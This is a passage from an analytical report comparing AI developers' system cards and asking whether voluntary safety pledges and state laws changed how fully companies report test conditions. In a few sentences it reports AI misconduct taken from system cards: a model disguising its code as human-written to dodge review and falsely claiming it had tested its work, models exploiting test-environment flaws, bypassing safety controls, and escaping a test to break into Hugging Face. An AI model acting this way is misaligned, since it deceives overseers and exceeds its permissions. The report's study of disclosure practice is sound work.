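| Alignment | 91 | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Ordinary benchmarks | 15 | 56 | 40 |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary, introduction and other appendices | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 245 | 319 | 210 |

Between April and June, Anthropic added 41 pages on ordinary benchmarks and 28 on alignment, which together account for most of the growth. Alignment, welfare and benchmarks filled about two-thirds of the Fable 5 card. The severe-risk and cyber sections, which contain most of the dangerous-capability evaluations, filled about a sixth.

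Alignment also accounts for 70 of the 109 pages that Anthropic later cut for Fable 5.1. The newer card has no separate headings for several subjects that had them in June, including Claude's adherence to its constitution and its views on decision theory. But Anthropic added headings on possible blind spots in its automated behaviour audit and on how the fallback to another model affected the results. Those additions are more useful for interpreting a safety score than some of the material that disappeared, so the shorter card isn't necessarily less complete.

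OpenAI's system cards have expanded to similar subjects. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, covers mental health, users under 18, whether the models follow restrictions and whether they deceive users about obstacles.

The section on chemical and biological tests has hardly grown. It took up 16 pages of the Claude 4 card (pages 88 to 103), according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It took up about 13 pages for Mythos Preview and 16 each for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its share of the card fell from 13% for Claude 4 to 5% for Fable 5.

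The same number of pages could still hold fuller descriptions of fewer tests, and there is some sign of this. The institute lists ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude 4, so each had about a page and a half on average. Anthropic gave a single test on modelling and designing RNA sequences four pages in the Fable 5 card and five in the Fable 5.1 card. The extra space makes a fuller description of the test's conditions more likely, although charts and discussion of the results could also fill it.

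Sections on how Anthropic ran its tests take up between 1% and 3% of each card. They fill about seven pages of the Mythos Preview card, six of the Fable 5 card and three of the Fable 5.1 card. Of the seven pages in the Mythos Preview card, four cover contamination, two cover a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge) and one covers a software-testing harness. These page counts understate what Anthropic discloses, because most test conditions appear beside a score or in a footnote.

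In a footnote to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) explained that Mythos's score on OSWorld had changed because the company had fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Without this one sentence, a reader who compared two cards could easily have mistaken the change in score for a change in the model.

The two later cards don't list a contamination section in their tables of contents. Anthropic may discuss contamination under individual benchmarks instead, but the change is consistent with Simula's finding that the company disclosed less about it for Fable 5 than it had before. The longest card in the table therefore contains less information about at least one condition than some shorter cards do.

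### Length and STREAM scores

Reed and colleagues graded three frontier reports in 2025, the only ones with STREAM scores. For its best-scoring test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 55% of the applicable criteria. On the same measure, Anthropic's Claude 4 report scored 48% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report scored 26%. The Claude 4 report was by far the longest of the three but scored second, while the Gemini report was the shortest and scored lowest.

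Even that order is uncertain, because the paper may have swapped its totals for OpenAI and Anthropic. If it did, Claude 4 comes first and the order by score matches the order by length.

Neither result would establish much. There are only six ways to rank three reports, so ranking them by score would give the same order as ranking them by length one time in six by chance. A correlation based on three points has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each report also came from a different company, so we can't separate the effect of length from other differences between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone would need to grade several cards from the same company, preferably on the same tests, to learn whether its longer cards are more complete.

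A card's total length is also a poor measure to compare with its STREAM score. The benchmarks that Reed and colleagues graded took up only part of 16 pages in Claude 4's 120-page card, so another hundred pages on alignment would not have changed the score.

A long section can seem thorough and still miss many of the checklist's criteria. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's chemical and biological section with a "high level of detail", but no test in it met 60% of the criteria on either total. The institute judged the section as a whole, which covered many tests and compared the results with human and AI baselines.

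### Following one test through several cards

Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, shows how hard it is to compare test conditions over time, even within one company. Anthropic gave it about a page in the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. Nine days later, the company published the Opus 4.7 card. The Future of Life Institute used that card for its notes, which list 35 challenges with ten trials each, so readers had access to the size of the test set and the number of attempts.

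Cybench then disappears from the headings.

| Cyber test with its own heading | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes | No | No |
| CyberGym | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firefox 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitBench | No | Yes | Yes |
| OSS-Fuzz | No | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitGym | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic had a good reason to replace Cybench, since Opus 4.7 had solved it in 96% of attempts. Campsie and colleagues note that developers need harder tests as models improve, but that every replacement interrupts the comparison with earlier models. Replacing a test also interrupts comparisons of reporting. An auditor can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept disclosing the number of trials on Cybench, because there were no later results to report.

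Only Firefox 147, a test that involves attacking the Firefox browser, has a heading in all three cards. Its section shrank from about two pages in April to one in June and September, so the test got less space in the 319-page card than in the 245-page one. Anthropic may have relied on readers to find the set-up in the earlier card, or the first version may have included more discussion.

Readers can more easily tell which safeguards were on during a test, because Anthropic begins each card with a general rule. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the final model with safeguards on unless it indicated otherwise. For Fable 5, it used the version with or without extra safeguards depending on the purpose of each test, and said it would state which one it had used. It kept that rule for Fable 5.1.

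However, the Fable 5.1 rule contains a contradiction. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in the evaluations section but "more permissive safeguards" in the executive summary. The second description must be closer to the truth, because Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused some malicious requests and mentions a separate helpful-only version. A reader who took "no safeguards" literally would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that a Mythos 5.1 score measured the model's ability with its refusals removed.

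| Condition | What a reader can follow across Anthropic's 2026 cards |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | No continuous record on Cybench, since its results stop |
| Attempts | Ten trials per Cybench challenge for Opus 4.7, then no later results |
| Exclusions | 35 Cybench challenges for Opus 4.7, then no later results |
| Safeguards | A general rule in each card, with one contradiction for Fable 5.1 |

OpenAI has been more consistent in reporting results on its own hacking challenges. For both o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 a year later, it ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, so readers can compare the two results without correcting for the number of attempts. OpenAI kept up a good practice here, but that doesn't show that the newer card was more complete. Two companies and a few tests can't represent the industry, and an auditor who picked different tests might find a different pattern.

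### The case for long cards

Reed and colleagues' overall impression in October 2025 was that model reporting had become more detailed. They didn't measure the change, but cards published since then contain a lot of detail that wouldn't fit in a short document.

Anthropic's Fable 5 card, for example, has several pages on mistakes the model made during internal use. In one case it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, and in another it claimed to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic also reported that the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

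Outsiders can ask specific questions about disclosures like these, such as how many completions Anthropic monitored or how the tester's environment was set up. Anthropic also explained why it treated one test as inconclusive, in enough detail for readers to dispute the decision. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range for a higher level of risk on influence campaigns, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

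Public scrutiny of a long system card can change a developer's policy quickly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* reports that one safeguard reduced Fable 5's performance without notifying users, and that the reaction was so negative that Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. If a shorter card had omitted the safeguard, Anthropic would have avoided the criticism and users would have been worse off.

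### The cost to readers

Mowshowitz welcomed the reversal but complained that Anthropic had buried the disclosure in the card. He reads these documents more closely than almost anyone, but he admitted to skipping parts of the 319 pages. By September he was concentrating on what had changed, as he explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*. That is a sensible way to handle frequent releases, but it makes long-standing omissions easy to miss, such as a developer never reporting the number of runs on a test.

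AI models can do some of the reading. Mowshowitz used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer questions about the Fable 5 card because Fable 5's own safeguards prevented it from answering them. A model can find every mention of "pass@k" in seconds, so length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Finding what is missing is harder because the reader first has to know what to look for. A checklist such as STREAM would help both people and models find omissions.

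Longer cards also give developers more room to contradict themselves. Anthropic originally rated alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card but "very low" later in the document. It corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication. The mistake made the model look riskier, so it wasn't an attempt to reassure readers.

On the same day, Anthropic corrected its account of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. It had described a grading change that it hadn't yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. A completeness check would have counted the grading as reported, even though the description was wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders would have struggled to find the error from the card alone.

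*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) offers a better standard than length. Drawing on decades of work in corporate sustainability reporting, it argues that a company should decide who will read a report and what decisions it should inform. In formal reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence those decisions. By that standard, a system card falls short if it reports an important test condition where few readers will find it.

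They also want companies to cover the same topics each year, with the same formats and methods, so that readers can compare reports. Their article is about AI companies' disclosures in general and doesn't grade system cards, but the cards don't meet this standard. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful.

SecureBio reported in only a few lines that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, based on at least ten runs, and didn't refuse any questions. If a developer used 150 words to describe the conditions of each of ten dangerous capability evaluations, that would add 1,500 words, or about 5% of the length of an average card in the Free Systems collection.

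## Did the voluntary commitments change what developers report?

The commitments probably led more companies to publish safety frameworks, but little evidence suggests that they led companies to describe their tests more fully. Nobody has measured the effect directly, so the evidence is limited to scores for how well companies kept their pledges, a few system cards that companies published late or not at all, and the timing of new laws, which may have mattered more than the pledges.

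### The comparison nobody has made

A convincing study would apply one checklist, such as STREAM, to cards from before and after the Seoul summit of May 2024, covering both companies that signed the commitments and companies that didn't. It would need the non-signatories because reporting might have improved anyway. For example, if signatories went from disclosing 30% of the required details to 50%, while non-signatories went from 10% to 25%, the estimated effect would be five percentage points, the difference between gains of 20 and 15. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the commitments, which is doubtful because companies choose whether to sign.

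None of the existing audits has this design. The three reports that Reed and colleagues examined were all published in 2025 by signatories. The Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same questions only in 2023 and 2024, and its 2024 edition came out in the same month as the summit.

The Audit Cards survey by Staufer and colleagues comes closer, since it covers reports from before and after the summit. They didn't compare years, or signatories with non-signatories, but some of their scores are relevant. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5, first published in March 2024, two months before the summit, and later revised, scored highest. Mistral, which signed at Seoul, and DeepSeek, which didn't, tied for the lowest score. These are only three companies, but one would expect different scores if signing made a large difference.

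The 2025 transparency index allows a comparison of signatories and non-signatories at a single point in time. Eight of its 13 companies had signed at Seoul, and three of those eight (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of their risk evaluations when they released their models, as did one of the five non-signatories, AI21 Labs. One company in each group also released the code and prompts behind its capability tests. The difference between three in eight and one in five could easily be due to chance.

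An auditor could do part of the missing study now by grading OpenAI's GPT-4 card and Anthropic's Claude 3 card, which both predate the summit, and comparing them with the same companies' later cards. A comparison group would be harder to find. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous capability evaluations for the Alibaba and DeepSeek models, so an auditor would have nothing to grade with STREAM.

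### Scores against the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using information the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

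Companies did better on the public reporting commitment, averaging 64%, but that average combines easy indicators with hard ones. Signatories were much more likely to publish information that helps sell a model than information about its dangers. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only seven reported on societal risks, and five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported their safety evaluations. Of those five, only Anthropic and OpenAI also got credit for reporting their adversarial testing.

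The five companies that reported safety evaluations were all among the seven that signed in July 2023. None of the eight that signed that September did so, even though their version of the pledge set a lower threshold for which models needed a report. If the pledge had driven reporting, the September signers should have reported at least as much as the July signers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The later group included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which had less reason to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

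*MIT Technology Review* had earlier reached a similar conclusion. For the first anniversary of the commitments, it asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on public reporting.

The scores involve a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the marks, compared with 89% for the transparency index, partly because the commitments are vaguely worded. The paper gives two different averages for the commitment on protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. To earn the point for reporting safety evaluations, a company needs public evidence that it reported some, but it doesn't have to describe the scaffold or the number of attempts.

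Wang and colleagues scored each company once, so their results measure compliance rather than change. A company that published safety evaluations before it signed would get the same point as one that started because of the pledge. The researchers recommend that future commitments require progress reports, in part to clarify whether companies act differently because of a pledge.

### Signatories and their grades

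The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies promised a specific document, a safety framework, by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. More frameworks followed, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several from companies that had attracted little attention for safety work, such as Naver and G42. But two signatories covered by the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), still had not published a framework two years after the summit.

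The table shows the index's grades for risk assessment next to three signs of voluntary cooperation. The G7 report is a long Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire on safety practices, and the OECD publishes companies' answers.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Filed a G7 report | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B | C+ |
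| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | D | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | D | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | D+ | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Not graded | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | D | F |

Signatories' grades range from C+ to F, so a signature alone is a poor guide to how well a company assesses and reports risks. Every company above an F had signed, but with only nine companies this is weak evidence that signing had an effect. If four of the nine were going to get an F regardless of who had signed, both non-signatories would be among those four by chance one time in six.

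Self-selection makes even that pattern hard to interpret, since companies that already planned to test and report had less to lose by signing. Both non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute cautions that Chinese companies face different expectations about voluntary pledges. Z.ai allows a rough comparison, because it is Chinese and did sign, and it got the same F as the other two.

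Filing the G7 report corresponds more closely to the grades, as the three companies that did so are the three with a C+. A signature costs little, while answering a long questionnaire for publication takes staff time, so it is probably a better sign that a company was willing to report in the first place. (The three Chinese companies aren't based in G7 countries, so their absence means less.)

The fall in grades since the Future of Life Institute's December edition isn't evidence about the pledge either. Both editions came out well after the summit, and by the later one the companies had released new models and the panel had a new member. Grades fell for six of the eight companies graded both times, including the two that hadn't signed the pledge.

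The panel's outlook may also have influenced the grades. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. Such a penalty could explain part of Mistral's low grade, but not why the company hasn't published the framework it promised.

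### Late and missing cards

In spring and summer 2025, three signatories released prominent models without a card.

| Model | Release | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also brief, and the fuller report that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, three months after the release. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 and said it wasn't a frontier model. The same pledges applied when the company published a detailed report on o3 two days after releasing GPT-4.1.

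It is hard to say whether any of the three companies broke a promise. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model, and the White House commitment covers only models more powerful than those already available. A company can therefore argue that it kept its promise because the model was labelled "experimental" or because it already offered a stronger one.

For about a year after the summit, developers faced few binding rules on frontier AI, so any strong effect of the pledges themselves should have been easiest to see then. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had yet passed a law on frontier AI, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only that August. Anthropic published its long Claude 4 card in this period, while Google and xAI were late.

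xAI's later record suggests that something else mattered more. The company, now called SpaceXAI, signed in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's notes on biological and cyber tests for Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, draw on just two pages of the card. The first Grok model with extensive documentation, according to Free Systems, was Grok 4.6, which the company released on 12 August 2026, as SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) records. That was almost 27 months after the pledge, seven months after California's law took effect and ten days after the EU could begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

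The timing fits the laws better than the pledge, but a simpler explanation is that SpaceXAI had a more capable model to test. It presented Grok 4.6 as equal to GPT-5.6 Sol on a composite of nine benchmarks. A Chinese news report on the launch, 凤凰网's *剑指GPT-5.6 Sol，SpaceXAI发布Grok 4.6模型* (2026), describes the safety evaluation as the largest yet, with testing before and after release and by third parties.

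### What frameworks promise and what cards contain

A company can publish a good framework and still say little in its cards, so ratings of frameworks should be considered separately. The most detailed ratings are by the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

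Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues assessed what each company had written, not whether the company had followed it. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries behind the criteria have had decades to develop their practices.

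These percentages can't be compared with STREAM scores because the two checklists measure different things. Anthropic had the highest-rated framework of the 12, yet Reed and colleagues gave its Claude 4 report no credit for describing elicitation. A company can also disclose the number of attempts in a card even if its framework never required it.

It is also hard to tell when a company has broken a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. If a company promises in its framework to share results "as appropriate", leaving them out of a system card does not clearly break that promise.

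They also found that some companies appeared to have weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. That conflicts with the Seoul text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, in which the signatories accepted that their approaches might change but agreed to be open about this, "including their reasons, through public updates". According to the Future of Life Institute, by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards covered more subjects over the same period, so weaker pause pledges don't imply worse cards. But they do suggest that companies treat a voluntary promise as something they can revise when it becomes burdensome.

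OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is a rare case of a promise specific enough to compare with a system card. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

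OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This partly answers the accusation, because the cards do contain extensive test results. But the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, which would mean that readers were missing that assessment as well as a label. The accusation is unproven. It also concerns tiers, so OpenAI could satisfy it by adding four numbers to each card without revealing more about how it ran the tests.

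### What the law requires

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, because of California's SB 53. The law, adopted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear.

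SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model or substantially modified version. In it, according to the Future of Life Institute, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took under its framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar provisions, and the Illinois law also requires an independent audit. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

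SB 53 is much stricter about timing than either set of pledges. It requires developers to publish the report before or when they deploy the model. Grok 4's six-week delay would probably have broken the law had it applied in 2025. The law also covers modified versions of models, which should make it harder to release an updated frontier model without a report.

The provision is hardly stricter on test conditions. A developer has to summarise its assessments and results, but the provision doesn't mention scaffolds, attempts, excluded tasks or the safeguards in force during a test. A summary could plausibly comply while leaving out all four. A company that reported a pass@12 score without saying it had allowed 12 attempts would mislead its readers, but it wouldn't obviously have omitted anything the provision requires.

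The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and meet standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It also sets standards for elicitation, including that testers should match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. Reproducing a test requires a record of the scaffold, the number of runs, the tasks left out and the model version, so a company that follows the code should have most of the details that auditors want.

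However, the code's model reports go to the EU's AI Office, and companies may publish only a summary. Public cards could therefore stay the same even if regulators receive much better information. If a card in late 2026 didn't mention attempts, an outside auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had failed to record them or had reported them only to the regulator.

Not every developer has accepted the code. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral signed the whole code and still got an F for risk assessment, below Meta's D+, so signing this document was no better a guide to the grades than signing at Seoul. (The index collected its evidence before EU enforcement began in August 2026.)

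Regulators' ability to check what companies tell them will matter too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI complaint fits that description, since it came from a nonprofit that compared a framework with three cards. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more optimistic and describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

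SB 53 could perversely lead cautious companies to promise less, because the state can penalise them for breaking their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that promised to report the number of attempts for every test would take on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework would avoid.

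### Other explanations for better reporting

Where reporting has improved since 2024, the pledges have to compete with at least four other causes.

Law is an obvious explanation for changes from late 2025 onwards. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI created its Frontier Governance Framework because of a legal requirement. But law can't explain improvements made before companies could anticipate it. California's reporting duties entered SB 53 only in July 2025, through amendments announced in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and Anthropic's cards had become much longer by then.

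Some of that growth came from models becoming more capable. Anthropic published a short card for Sonnet 5 and a much longer one for the more capable Fable 5 in the same month, under the same pledges and laws. A developer whose model might help with a cyberattack has more to test, and more to explain if it wants to release the model anyway. Greater capability accounts for the number of tests better than it accounts for how well the developer describes each one.

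There is evidence that outside criticism led companies to disclose more. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index team asked companies for specific items, and they disclosed new information in response. There is no similar evidence for the Seoul pledge. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was affecting companies' internal discussions, but he has an interest in saying so, and xAI stopped answering the survey in 2026.

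Accidents can also change what a company is willing to support. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, requested tougher rules in August 2026, the month after its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That incident is a more likely reason for the reversal than a pledge OpenAI had signed two years earlier.

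These causes overlap so much after 2025 that they would be hard to separate even with a well-designed audit of current cards. Comparing companies that face the same laws would help, as would comparing models of similar ability from the same developer.

### Did the pledges become law?

The pledges may have had their main effect indirectly, by establishing a norm that legislators later adopted. The timing fits, since companies promised public reports in 2023 and safety frameworks in 2024, and SB 53 made both compulsory in 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* finds that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published frameworks, with laws passed in three states and legislation proposed in Michigan.

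Twelve companies had frameworks by the time of SaferAI's study. The Seoul deadline was probably part of the reason, particularly for companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere, which had no framework before the summit. Because frameworks already existed, legislators could require them, and companies would have found it awkward to argue that this was impossible.

However, the three best-known frameworks are older than the Seoul pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version a few days before the summit. By then, all three companies were also publishing system cards or technical reports. For them, the pledge mostly described what they were already doing, and their cards contain most of the detail today. Wiener's office also credits the bill's reporting duties to an expert group convened by California's governor, not to the summit. That group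 could have drawn on the companies' existing practice without any pledge.

The evidence that the commitments changed reporting is therefore fairly good for frameworks and weak for test conditions. Signatories of the Seoul text agreed to publish a framework by a set date, and most eventually did. The text specified no document or date for reporting on tests, and what signatories later published ranged from nothing to hundreds of pages. The American laws have the same gap, perhaps partly because they were built on existing practice.
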